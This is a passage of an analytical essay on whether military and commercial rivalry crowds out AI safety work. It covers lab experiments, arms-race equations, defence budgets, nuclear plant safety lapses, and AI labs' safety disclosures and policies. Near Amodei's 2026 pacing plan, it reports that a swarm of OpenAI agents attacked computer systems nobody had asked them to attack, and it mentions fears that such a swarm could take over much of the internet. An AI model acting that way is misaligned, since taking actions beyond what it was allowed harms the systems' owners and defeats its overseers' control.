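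In two other versions of their game, losers could destroy their own output, either before or after learning how much the winner wanted. This option could reduce spending on conflict even among strangers, because winning is worth less if the loser's output has been destroyed.

*Make Him an Offer He Can't Refuse* reports an experiment in which one player could offer a rival money to avoid a contest. Theory predicts that if the offer is binding, the rival will accept a deal that strongly favours the first player. If it isn't binding, the first player should offer nothing and the two should always fight. Binding offers reduced conflict, although 30 per cent of the people who received one turned it down, and the offers were more equal than predicted. Despite the prediction, non-binding offers also left the players better off, but by less than binding ones.

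Letting players talk is a less reliable way to get them to cooperate. Abbink describes experiments by Powell and Wilson in which six people could arm, defend themselves or attack one another at any time. Groups earned between 14 and 71 per cent of the maximum possible. Some learned to cooperate, while others earned less over time. A follow-up by Smith and colleagues let players talk and form alliances. Allowing alliances did not significantly change earnings, but results varied so much between the few sessions that the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

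### Playing an AI race

The race games mentioned at the start come closer to the choice that AI companies face. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that players who were behind preferred the unsafe option. This is compatible with the finding that weaker players cut back in ordinary contests, where giving up saves them money. Cutting safety is a gamble, and players who are behind have less to lose if it fails.

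In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a company that has earned little so far has little to lose by choosing Unsafe. Competitors that are behind also take more risk in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Stafford. A lab that falls behind might therefore become more dangerous even if it spends less on the race.

A closer test of crowding out would replace the choice between Safe and Unsafe with a budget. Each player would split it between capability, which raises their own odds of winning, and safety, which raises the chance that the prize survives for either player. Experimenters could then change only what the loser keeps, to see whether players move money from safety to capability when they have more to lose. The budget illustration predicts that, at m = 1, capability's share would double from 25 to 50 per cent when the loser gets nothing instead of half the prize.

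### From students to governments

Participants earned about $30 each in Duffy and Kim's experiment and about £13 each in Baik's. Experimenters cannot make people face a real catastrophe, so these games lack both the fear of catastrophe that might restrain a government and the fear of conquest that might drive it on.

Participants also knew the rules. Duffy and Kim gave their students a table showing the payoff for every combination of choices and quizzed them on it before they began. The close match with theory in some experiments therefore shows that people can find an equilibrium when they know how spending affects the outcome. Governments and AI companies have no such table, and they don't know important values such as decisiveness and the chance of a disaster.

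Governments and companies are groups, and Sheremeta reports that groups overspend even more than individuals do, perhaps because people are generous to their own side and hostile to the other. Larger groups also tend to beat smaller ones, even when theory predicts otherwise. Durham's experiments supported the paradox of power, but they tested pairs of individuals, and the advantage of larger groups is another reason to be cautious about applying the paradox to countries.

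Kimbrough, Laughren and Sheremeta (2017), in *War and Conflict in Economics*, reviewed laboratory and field evidence and concluded that it often confirms the basic implications of conflict theory but raises important challenges to how economists model conflict. The experiments give fairly good grounds for expecting rivals in AI to compete harder when the prize grows or luck matters less. They give much weaker grounds for any particular figure, such as the 50 per cent of compute that Gan's racing labs put into research. The results for ordinary contests also do not show whether the extra effort would be diverted from safety.

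## Evidence from military budgets

Two parts of the crowding-out argument concern whether threats make states arm and what states give up to pay for doing so. Military budgets are a harder test of both than laboratory experiments.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. If x and y are the arms of two countries, his model is

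dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The left side of each equation is the rate at which one country's arms grow. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue" because a country's existing arms exhaust it and slow further growth. The constants g and h are grievances, which lead a country to arm even when its neighbour is unarmed.

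If ab is greater than kl, fatigue outweighs reaction and both countries settle at a fixed level of arms. For two identical countries, that level is g/(a − k). If a and g are both 1, each country ends up with 2 units of arms when k is 0.5 and 5 units when k is 0.8. Once k reaches 1, arms grow without limit. Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", whereas the contest models assume that rivals calculate.

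Richardson tested his model on the spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914, which grew exponentially, as one solution of the equations predicts. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains why this is weak evidence. Spending would have grown the same way if generals and arms makers in each country had won a larger budget every year regardless of what happened abroad, or if both sides had been reacting to a third. The results are also sensitive to how a researcher measures arms, which exchange rate they use, how long they assume countries take to respond and what else they control for, so someone who tries enough combinations can confirm almost any prior belief.

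Most surveys have found limited evidence that any pair of countries follows stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have ended after that, around when both became nuclear powers.

### Threatening neighbours

Comparing many countries gives firmer results than following one pair. *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* (Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett, 2012) covers 165 countries between 1950 and 2000. It estimates each country's risk of a deadly military clash with another state, using factors such as the distance and trade between them and their political systems, and compares that risk with military spending. A rise of one percentage point in the predicted risk was associated with 3 per cent more military spending. If that effect compounds, a country spending 3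 per cent of its GDP on its military would spend about 4 per cent after a ten-point rise in risk.

This method comes closer than Richardson's to measuring the external threat, since a country can be in danger even when its enemies are not adding to their arsenals. But it does not separate the chance of a war from how much harm losing one would do, and the two have different roles in the contest models.

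Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Military Expenditure*, looked at neighbours' budgets instead. They averaged data on 161 countries from 1960 to 1999 over five-year periods, which left 563 complete observations. The average country spent 3.4 per cent of its GDP on the military. The table gives their estimates of how each factor affected that share, with the others held constant.

| Influence | Change in military spending, in percentage points of GDP |
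|---|---|
| International war during the period | +2.5 |
| Civil war during the period | +1.8 |
| An earlier international war since 1945 | +1.3 |
| Neighbours spend one more point of their GDP | +0.6 |
| Full democracy instead of dictatorship | −2.0 |

The 0.6 in the fourth row (0.603 before rounding) has the same role as k/a in Richardson's equations. If two neighbours both have a new reason to arm, each also responds to the other's increase, so spending in both rises by 1/(1 − 0.603), or 2.5, times the original increase. Collier and Hoeffler call this factor the arms race multiplier.

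They use Chile and Argentina to illustrate the case in which only one country has a new reason to spend more. Suppose that Chile decides to spend an extra $100 million on military aircraft, and that each country worries only about the other. Argentina responds by spending more, Chile responds in turn, and eventually Chile is spending $157 million more than before and Argentina $95 million more. Chile has gained an advantage of $62 million, and each dollar of that advantage has cost it about $2.50 instead of the $1 it expected.

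These multipliers are probably too high. When two countries respond to each other, a regression cannot easily separate one response from the other. If the two respond equally strongly and their other reasons for arming are unrelated, a true response of 0.34 appears as 0.60 in a simple regression. The multiplier for a shared reason to arm would then be 1.5 instead of 2.5. Collier and Hoeffler argue that their measure of neighbours' spending, which they weight by the size of each economy, partly avoids this problem. They also accept that governments may copy their neighbours without feeling threatened, because they have no better guide to how much to spend on an army.

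In 2002, Collier and Hoeffler found that foreign aid had no effect on military spending, but in the published version, *Unintended Consequences* (2007), they found that aid was an important influence. Neighbours' spending matters in both versions, which makes it the more dependable finding.

Many military build-ups have little to do with rivals. In *Defense Spending*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*, Balima, Bebee and colleagues (2026) identified 215 occasions since 1946 on which a country's military spending rose by at least one percentage point of GDP. They used GPT-5 to classify the reasons for the 116 build-ups that happened in peacetime, then checked the answers by hand. Only 59 of these were due to foreign threats or alliances and had no domestic causes, such as oil money or fear of a coup. Military budgets therefore do respond to threats, but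 a rise in spending is poor evidence that a threat caused it.

### What conflict costs

Military spending averages 3.4 per cent of GDP, far less than the simplest guns-versus-butter model implies. In that model, states would spend so little only if decisiveness, m, were about 0.035, which would give a side that outspent its rival two to one only a 50.6 per cent chance of winning. A likelier explanation is that some output is secure from the rival, as in Caruso's version of the model.

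Fighting costs much more than arming. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) reports that output falls by about 3 per cent when a major conflict starts on a country's territory. The loss reaches about 7 per cent within five years and is still visible after a decade. Countries that fight also keep paying for arms afterwards. Collier and Hoeffler report that the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000 left Ethiopia spending 7 per cent of its GDP on the military and Eritrea spending 24 per cent.

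Skaperdas and Vaidya count litigation, lobbying and the protection of property as conflict too. They argue that conflict, defined this way, costs far more than the distortions from taxes and trade barriers that economists usually study. The amount that a threatened government takes from other uses is a narrower figure, but it is the most relevant to crowding out.

### Cuts, taxes or debt

*How governments finance and defund military spending* (Bolouri, Lohse and Qari, 2026) estimates, from data on 167 countries, that governments cover an increase in military spending mostly by borrowing.

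| | Borrowing | Higher taxes | Civilian cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Countries with low debt | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Countries with high debt | 41% | 33% | 26% |

Larger military build-ups bring deeper civilian cuts, but the average effect is easy to miss. Suppose a country with a GDP of 1,000 spends 300 on civilian programmes and adds 10 to its military budget. If civilian programmes lose 18 per cent of the military increase, their funding falls by 1.8, or 0.6 per cent of civilian spending. If the economy and the civilian budget would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent that year, hospitals and schools still receive more money than before.

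This may be why a historical study of public finance found little sign that governments cut social budgets to pay for military booms. The study, Marzian and Trebesch's *Guns and Butter*, examined 114 booms in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022. Governments paid for wartime booms mainly with debt and for peacetime ones with a more even mix of debt and taxes. In an earlier version with slightly different data, the Kiel Institute put the average build-up at five years and 1.5 percentage points of GDP. Taxpayers bore the cost later. According to the Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025), tax revenues were still 20 to 30 per cent higher more than a decade afterwards, and top tax rates were about 15 points higher.

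Balima and colleagues reach a conclusion between the two. They find that countries cover about two thirds of a typical military spending boom by running larger deficits, and that social spending does not fall on average. It does fall substantially where a government pays for the boom mainly by shifting money within its budget. In wartime, it falls in real terms however the government raises the money.

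Studies of health and education disagree in a similar way. *The Illusion of Choice* (Domke, Eichenberg and Kelleher, 1983) found no general trade-off between defence and welfare in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany after 1948. *Do Military Expenditures Crowd Out Health-Care Expenditures?* (Fan, Liu and Coyte, 2018) did find one in data on 197 countries from 2000 to 2013. The later sample includes many poor countries, which cannot borrow as easily. Recessions also make the evidence harder to interpret. *The Fiscal Legacy of War* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2025) shows that in American downturns since 1945, military spending and transfers to households rose together, typically financed by borrowing. A researcher who ignored the state of the economy could take this as evidence that military and social spending do not compete.

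Studies that look only at military build-ups may also understate how much funding civilian programmes lose to rivalry. Bolouri and colleagues find that when the military's share of GDP falls by 10 points, the civilian share rises by 5, but when the military share rises by 10, the civilian share drops by less than 2. Civilian programmes therefore gain more when a threat ends than they lose when it begins. If a rivalry drags on, part of their shortfall is the funding they would have gained had it ended, which does not appear in any budget as a cut.

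In AI safety, the lesson that threatened governments avoid hard choices by borrowing applies to money much more than to people and time. A treasury can sell bonds within days, and an AI company can raise money from investors, but neither can quickly recruit experienced safety researchers or gain the months that a careful evaluation takes.

### Defence research and private research

Governments that feel threatened also pay for research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that this funding leads private companies to do more research of their own, rather than drawing scientists and engineers away from them. Their study, which covers industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France, is the best evidence against the claim that public research simply crowds out private research.

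The effect of public research funding is hard to measure because governments may give money to industries that are about to expand anyway. Moretti and colleagues addressed this by using changes in national defence research budgets, which depend largely on politics and military events. They predicted how much of each change would reach a given industry. When these changes raised public funding for an industry's research by 10 per cent, companies increased their own research spending by about 5 per cent. If the government spends 100 on an industry's research and companies spend 200, another 10 from the government would lead companies to spend about 10 more. The companies hired more researchers rather than just paying higher salaries. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries.

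One possible explanation for this is that public contracts pay for laboratories that companies also use for their own products. Another is that military discoveries lead to commercial ones. *Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki, 2025) estimates that a temporary rise in military spending of 1 per cent of GDP could raise long-run productivity by a quarter of a per cent. However, the OECD's *The fiscal and economic impacts of higher defence spending* (2026) describes the economic benefits as uncertain and liable to fade.

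An older study, Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), suggests the opposite. It found that American public research spending went partly into higher pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closest to defence. Companies without government contracts then had to pay more for the same staff. Both findings can hold if the supply of researchers takes a few years to grow because people need time to train. An AI race that lasts only a few years would look more like Goolsbee's case.

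Neither study separates research that makes a technology stronger from research that makes it safer. If a government pays for more capable AI and companies respond by adding their own money, total research grows and safety's share may shrink. If the government funded reliability research instead, it might attract private money to that work.

### Safety at the plutonium plants

Health spending is also a poor stand-in for AI safety because hospitals do nothing to prevent weapons accidents, and a state that closes one does not endanger its rival. The closest historical equivalent is weapons programmes' efforts to prevent their own accidents and leaks. The evidence on those efforts consists mostly of case histories. Although scientists have measured how radiation from these programmes affected people, nobody has measured how much of it was due to rivalry.

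The Hanford site in Washington State made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Workers stored used reactor fuel under water before dissolving it in acid to extract the plutonium. Dissolving the fuel released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid. Making this step safer required almost nothing except longer storage, because half of the iodine decays every eight days. After 40 days, 97 per cent of it has decayed, and after 80 days, 99.9 per cent has.

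In 1945 the army wanted plutonium at once, so the Hanford plant shortened the time it let irradiated fuel cool before processing. *On the Home Front* (1992), Michele Gerber's history of the site, describes the consequences. A later reconstruction for the US government estimated that Hanford released roughly 700,000 curies of iodine-131, most of it in 1945, compared with around 20 curies from the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979.

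Hanford's managers then made fuel wait longer before processing, and the releases fell steeply within three years, even though the Cold War was beginning and the United States wanted more plutonium. The longer wait delayed only the first batch. Once a queue of fuel had built up, the plant could deliver as much each month as before, so the precaution no longer slowed production. Precautions that reduced output were less successful, and the reactors' discharges into the Columbia River rose with their power during the 1950s.

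In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, Hanford again set aside the precaution of letting fuel sit before processing it, and again the reason was military rivalry. The US Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the air, so Hanford deliberately processed fuel that had sat for only 16 days. Such fuel contains about 600 times as much iodine-131 as fuel that has sat for 90 days. The experiment, known as the Green Run, released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 over nearby towns and farms, and the government kept it secret until 1986.

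The Soviet plant, Mayak in the southern Urals, did much worse. From 1949 it poured liquid waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their drinking water. *Protracted Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in the Techa River Cohort* (Krestinina et al., 2005) followed almost 30,000 of those villagers over several decades and attributed to the radiation 63 per cent of the 61 leukaemia deaths and about 2.5 per cent of the 1,842 deaths from other cancers. In September 1957 the cooling failed in one of the plant's waste tanks and the tank exploded. The explosion contaminated a strip of land hundreds of kilometres long, and the authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people.

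The Soviet Union was behind in 1949, and Stafford and colleagues' model would predict that a hostile laggard takes more risk than the leader. But the Soviet government also used prisoners to build the plant and answered to no voters, which might explain the difference even without the arms race. Rivalry alone did not determine how the plants spent their money, either. In *Plutopia* (2013), Kate Brown compares the towns built for workers at Hanford and Mayak and describes how both governments paid for good housing, schools and shops to keep skilled workers content, while the plants dumped waste into the surrounding land and rivers. Keeping workers comfortable helped production, and it fared better than safety measures, which often didn't help production.

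Britain is a third case. Its reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, were meant to produce plutonium, but in the mid-1950s the government also wanted tritium for a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could stop the tests. Lorna Arnold, in *Windscale 1957* (1992), recounts how engineers altered the fuel and loaded new materials to increase the output of reactors they did not fully understand. One of the reactors caught fire in October 1957. Much of the hurry came from Britain's desire to regain American nuclear cooperation, so a race can put pressure on safety even when a country is trying to impress an ally.

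The reactors' chimneys had filters only because the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them during construction. Colleagues called them Cockcroft's Folly until the fire, when they caught much of the radioactive dust. Cockcroft, as a senior figure, was able to protect an expensive precaution in a hurried programme, though the filters did not slow production.

### Safety devices or new bombs

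In the early 1970s, engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed devices to stop a nuclear bomb from detonating in a crash or a fire. Bob Peurifoy, who led much of this work, pressed the armed services to fit them to older weapons. Eric Schlosser describes in *Command and Control* (2013) how the services put this off for years, partly because they preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

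This is crowding out within a single budget. The hazard externality explains little of it, since an accidental explosion of an American bomb would most likely have happened on American soil or at an allied base. The delay also had bureaucratic causes, as officers doubted that the old weapons were dangerous and disliked anything that might stop a bomb from working when they needed it.

In June 1990 the United States removed a short-range nuclear missile, one of the weapons that most worried Peurifoy, from bombers standing ready for take-off. The Soviet threat was fading by then, which fits the idea that rivalry had been holding safety back. But newspapers had just reported the danger and Congress was asking questions, so the order might have come that summer even if the threat had not faded.

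## Evidence from AI companies and governments

Schlosser could describe how officers weighed safety devices against new bombs because many of the documents and witnesses had become available by 2013. AI companies publish little about how they divide their money, compute and staff, so most of the evidence comes from what companies and governments have announced and the reasons they gave.

### What a direct test would need

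A direct test of crowding out would compare labs' safety spending before and after a change in the military threat. The labs must not have caused the change, and it must have left some other labs unaffected.

Suppose a foreign lab unexpectedly releases a very strong model, which alarms American labs that sell mainly to the military. Over the next year, the share of these labs' budgets that goes to safety falls from 8 to 5 per cent. At labs that sell only to consumers, it falls from 7 to 6 per cent. Whatever lowered the share at the consumer labs probably affected the military suppliers too, so the foreign release accounts for about 2 of the 3 points.

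Something similar happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. No American lab had been publishing the share of its resources that went to safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether that share changed. There is also no good comparison group, because the leading American labs all heard the same news and compete for many of the same customers. If DeepSeek made one of them speed up, the others had a reason to follow. With so few labs, one company's reorganisation could also hide any effect.

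Comparing different kinds of safety work within a single lab might work better. A foreign threat should do less harm to safety work that helps win the contest, such as making AI agents reliable, than to precautions against what a system might do afterwards, whereas a general shortage of compute would affect both. To test this, researchers would need to know the purpose of each job the lab runs on its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the user, model, data and chip-hours of every job. They estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to check whether a lab has slowed down, but it is too coarse to track safety work that takes only a few per cent of compute.

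### What the labs have disclosed

The best available figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate excludes staff, and the total excludes compute used to serve customers. If research and development took half of all Anthropic's compute, safety work would take 3 per cent of the whole, compared with the 5 per cent that Gan assumes. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports Anthropic's caution that the share does not measure its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model.

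One week of data cannot show whether the share spent on safety is changing, but it helps in estimating the amount. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You of the research group Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the July week was typical and research and development took more than about 18 per cent of that spending, Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute for safety was higher than its total compute spending in 2023. The amount spent on safety has therefore almost certainly grown, whether or not the share has.

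Anthropic also hints at a shortfall. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it writes that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. It does not say by how much, and the remark covers its measures of automation and oversight as well as compute.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. Even if a company kept such a promise, safety's share of its compute could fall, because the promised amount is fixed. If the company's compute grew threefold a year, a fifth of the original stock would be about 2 per cent of its total two years later.

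More recently, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring requires about 20 per cent more compute, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Monitoring would then take a sixth of the total compute for the work it covers. This is much more than Anthropic's 6 per cent, but it is for monitoring systems in use, whereas Anthropic's figure is for research and development.

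Records of what labs publish go back further than records of how they use compute. *how much of ai labs research is safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses a language model to sort the titles of labs' research by topic and estimates how the safety share changes over time at each company. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a paper listed in an index is not equivalent to a post on a company's website. Secrecy could also distort the estimates, since a lab in a close race has good reason to stop publishing its capability research. That would raise the safety share of its publications even if its researchers were doing less safety work.

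### Safety institutes and military budgets

Governments publish more figures, but few are comparable. The table lists each country's main AI safety body alongside one large item of military AI spending.

| Country | Safety body | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in 2024 | $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | About £66 million a year for the AI Security Institute, as of 2025 | More than £1 billion for a digital targeting network, announced in 2025 for delivery by 2027 |
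| China | No published budget | More than $1.6 billion a year, estimated from 2020 contracts |

The American military figure is more than a thousand times the safety figure. If Britain spreads its £1 billion over two years, its ratio is about eight to one. Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from what the figures include. The American request covers whole drones and uncrewed ships, while the British programme links sensors to weapons. The safety figures leave out research grants and armed forces' testing of their own systems, some of which would count as safety spending.

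The Chinese estimate comes from *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), in which Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined the Chinese military's public procurement records. The estimate excludes secret contracts and is now old. China's AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country at international meetings of safety institutes, is a network of existing organisations, so a single budget might not reveal much even if one were published.

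None of these figures shows crowding out, because a government with a large military budget and a small safety budget might have spent just as little on safety without military rivalry. The work that staff at these bodies do may be more informative. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to assess foreign rivals' AI systems as well as American ones. Assessing rivals' systems is closer to defence than to safety as defined here, so rivalry could reduce the institute's safety work without changing its budget.

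### Commitments that depend on rivals

All three leading American labs take their rivals' behaviour into account in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the danger has really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) warns that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones.

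Even before Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise in February 2026, its 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The same reasoning appears in Polborn's weakest-link model, where a player gains nothing by being more careful than the most reckless one.

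These clauses show that the companies expect rivalry to matter, but not how much it has reduced safety work. A company that wanted to spend less on safety for other reasons would also find its rivals' behaviour a convenient excuse, and its clauses would look the same.

Google gave a more explicitly geopolitical reason in February 2025, when it withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. However, companies may have dropped these bans for revenue as well as to help their country compete, and a company can drop such a ban without spending less on safety.

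### Amodei's plan and Trump's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to slow down, giving two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

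His plan has three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other steps, which are the ones that would limit speed, depend on what rivals do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic repeated this condition to investors and would go beyond evaluators only if the whole industry did. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

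President Trump answered the next day, telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). His remark implies that losing would be very bad, and the contest models predict less safety when a government believes that. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that AI needed some guardrails but warned against losing America's edge over China.

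Another reason Trump gave was that people who warned about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". Someone who doubts the danger has no reason to slow down even without a rival, so his reply does not show whether this doubt or his belief about a rival mattered more. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies also dismissed the labs' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

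David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied that the labs faced a dilemma. He told their leaders that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Sacks has a point about the labs' responsibility, but antitrust law makes some agreements between competitors risky, and Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government help.

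Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media also criticized the plan, calling it an American containment strategy, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. The Chinese reading is understandable, because Amodei wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of chips. Trump thought a slowdown would help China, while Chinese media thought it would hold China back. Either belief, even if mistaken, is enough to prevent an agreement.

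Some safety measures went ahead despite the rivalry. Within weeks the White House had signed an agreement with the labs on controls and audits. By then it had also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government penalised an AI lab for keeping safeguards, whereas in most race models a careful lab suffers because a rival overtakes it. Hegseth's January strategy told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI. Anthropic refused to remove its bans on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors.

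*Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's competing aims, recounts that a federal judge granted a temporary injunction against the department on 26 March. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that a judge ruled the designation unlawful in August.

Only the limit on autonomous weapons concerns safety in the sense used here. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and an attack on the wrong people caused by a model's error would be an accident. The limit on surveillance protects civil liberties. Neither limit is a budget item, so the dispute provides no evidence that money moved from safety to capability.

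The dispute shows how a government that feels threatened can make a safeguard harder to keep. Hegseth's race argument gave the Pentagon a motive to oppose Anthropic's limits, but officials also objected to a supplier deciding which lawful orders its product would follow, and they might have objected even without a rival. Anthropic kept its limits and accepted the consequences. In the same week, it dropped its unconditional safety promise. Voss attributes that change to competitive pressure, although the timing alone does not show that it was linked to the Pentagon's demands.

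### Labs that slowed down anyway

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026. According to Voss, its researchers had rated the cybersecurity risk from GPT-6 Astra as "Critical", the highest level in the company's framework. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company slowed development and release because of concerns about security and alignment.

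Fudenberg and Koh would expect this of a leading firm once the danger becomes high enough. But OpenAI's own agents had just embarrassed it, and another attack could have brought lawsuits and new regulation, so the losses it would suffer from an accident had risen along with everyone else's.

OpenAI's pause was also a small test of whether one lab's caution slows the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that it should if the commitment is convincing, while in Gan's model the effect depends on the size of the prize. Constantin reports that Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to pause. This is only one case, and OpenAI had not committed to a long delay.

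Three months later, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial because American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right about the gap, Anthropic gave up a large part of any lead it had, only weeks after telling investors that pacing had to be industry-wide. But part of the delay was for protection against theft, so fear of a rival may have been one reason for it.

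Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference of 46 to 76 days is about the closest thing in the public record to a measured shortfall, since it compares what one lab does alone with what its chief executive would accept for everyone. The measure is inexact because Amodei may have proposed more than he expects Congress to pass, and Anthropic describes its own wait as an experiment.

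Olle Häggström, a mathematician, thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself without human help. The waits would then add up to 12 weeks.

Investors did not seem to mind either measure. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Shares move for many reasons, but a fall would have been good evidence that investors thought caution was expensive.

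Amodei also argues that competition can raise safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic adopts a safety practice that attracts some recruits, and its rivals copy the practice to attract the same people. OpenAI's recent behaviour fits this account. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that outside organisations would examine its models and monitoring from the inside, two months after Anthropic had promised something similar. But the White House accord had encouraged such steps between the two announcements. *Two Anthropics* makes the same objection to older examples, noting that labs under similar regulatory pressure may develop similar safety policies without copying one another.

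### Safety work in China

Several signs suggest that attention to AI safety rose in China as American chip controls tightened, so rivalry may not always crowd out safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee published the second version of a national framework on AI safety, which discusses the possibility of humans losing control of AI. Neither document shows how much anyone spends on safety, and a government that values political control has reasons other than safety to want obedient AI.

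The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades on safety to the Chinese company DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Mistral came last even though the European Union leads in regulating AI safety, so poor grades are not confined to the United States and China, the two countries in the race.

All three companies trail the leaders in capability, so the grades fit the models in which laggards take more risks. They also fit a simpler explanation, that smaller or newer companies have fewer people to spare for safety. The institute grades policies and practices, so a company with little money can score badly without having diverted any of it from safety.

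An analysis on the website of Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that an Anthropic proposal for a conditional pause could work only if the United States and China both took part. The analysis also describes the proposal as part of a safety "narrative" the company has long been constructing.

### Whether the public responds to the China argument

A survey experiment can vary the threat presented to participants while holding everything else constant. Researchers could tell half of them that China is close to overtaking the United States in AI, tell the other half nothing about China, and ask both groups whether they support strict safety rules.

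The closest published experiment measured opinions about arms instead of safety rules. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe gave American adults different messages about AI competition with China. The messages emphasised either national leadership, the risks of an arms race or humanity's common interests. Participants were then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. The messages had little effect on opinions. People who read about the risks of an arms race favoured cooperation somewhat more strongly than military investment, but the message about national leadership had no clear effect. Many participants supported both policies and did not see them as alternatives. The survey took place in 2018, when few people had used a capable AI system.

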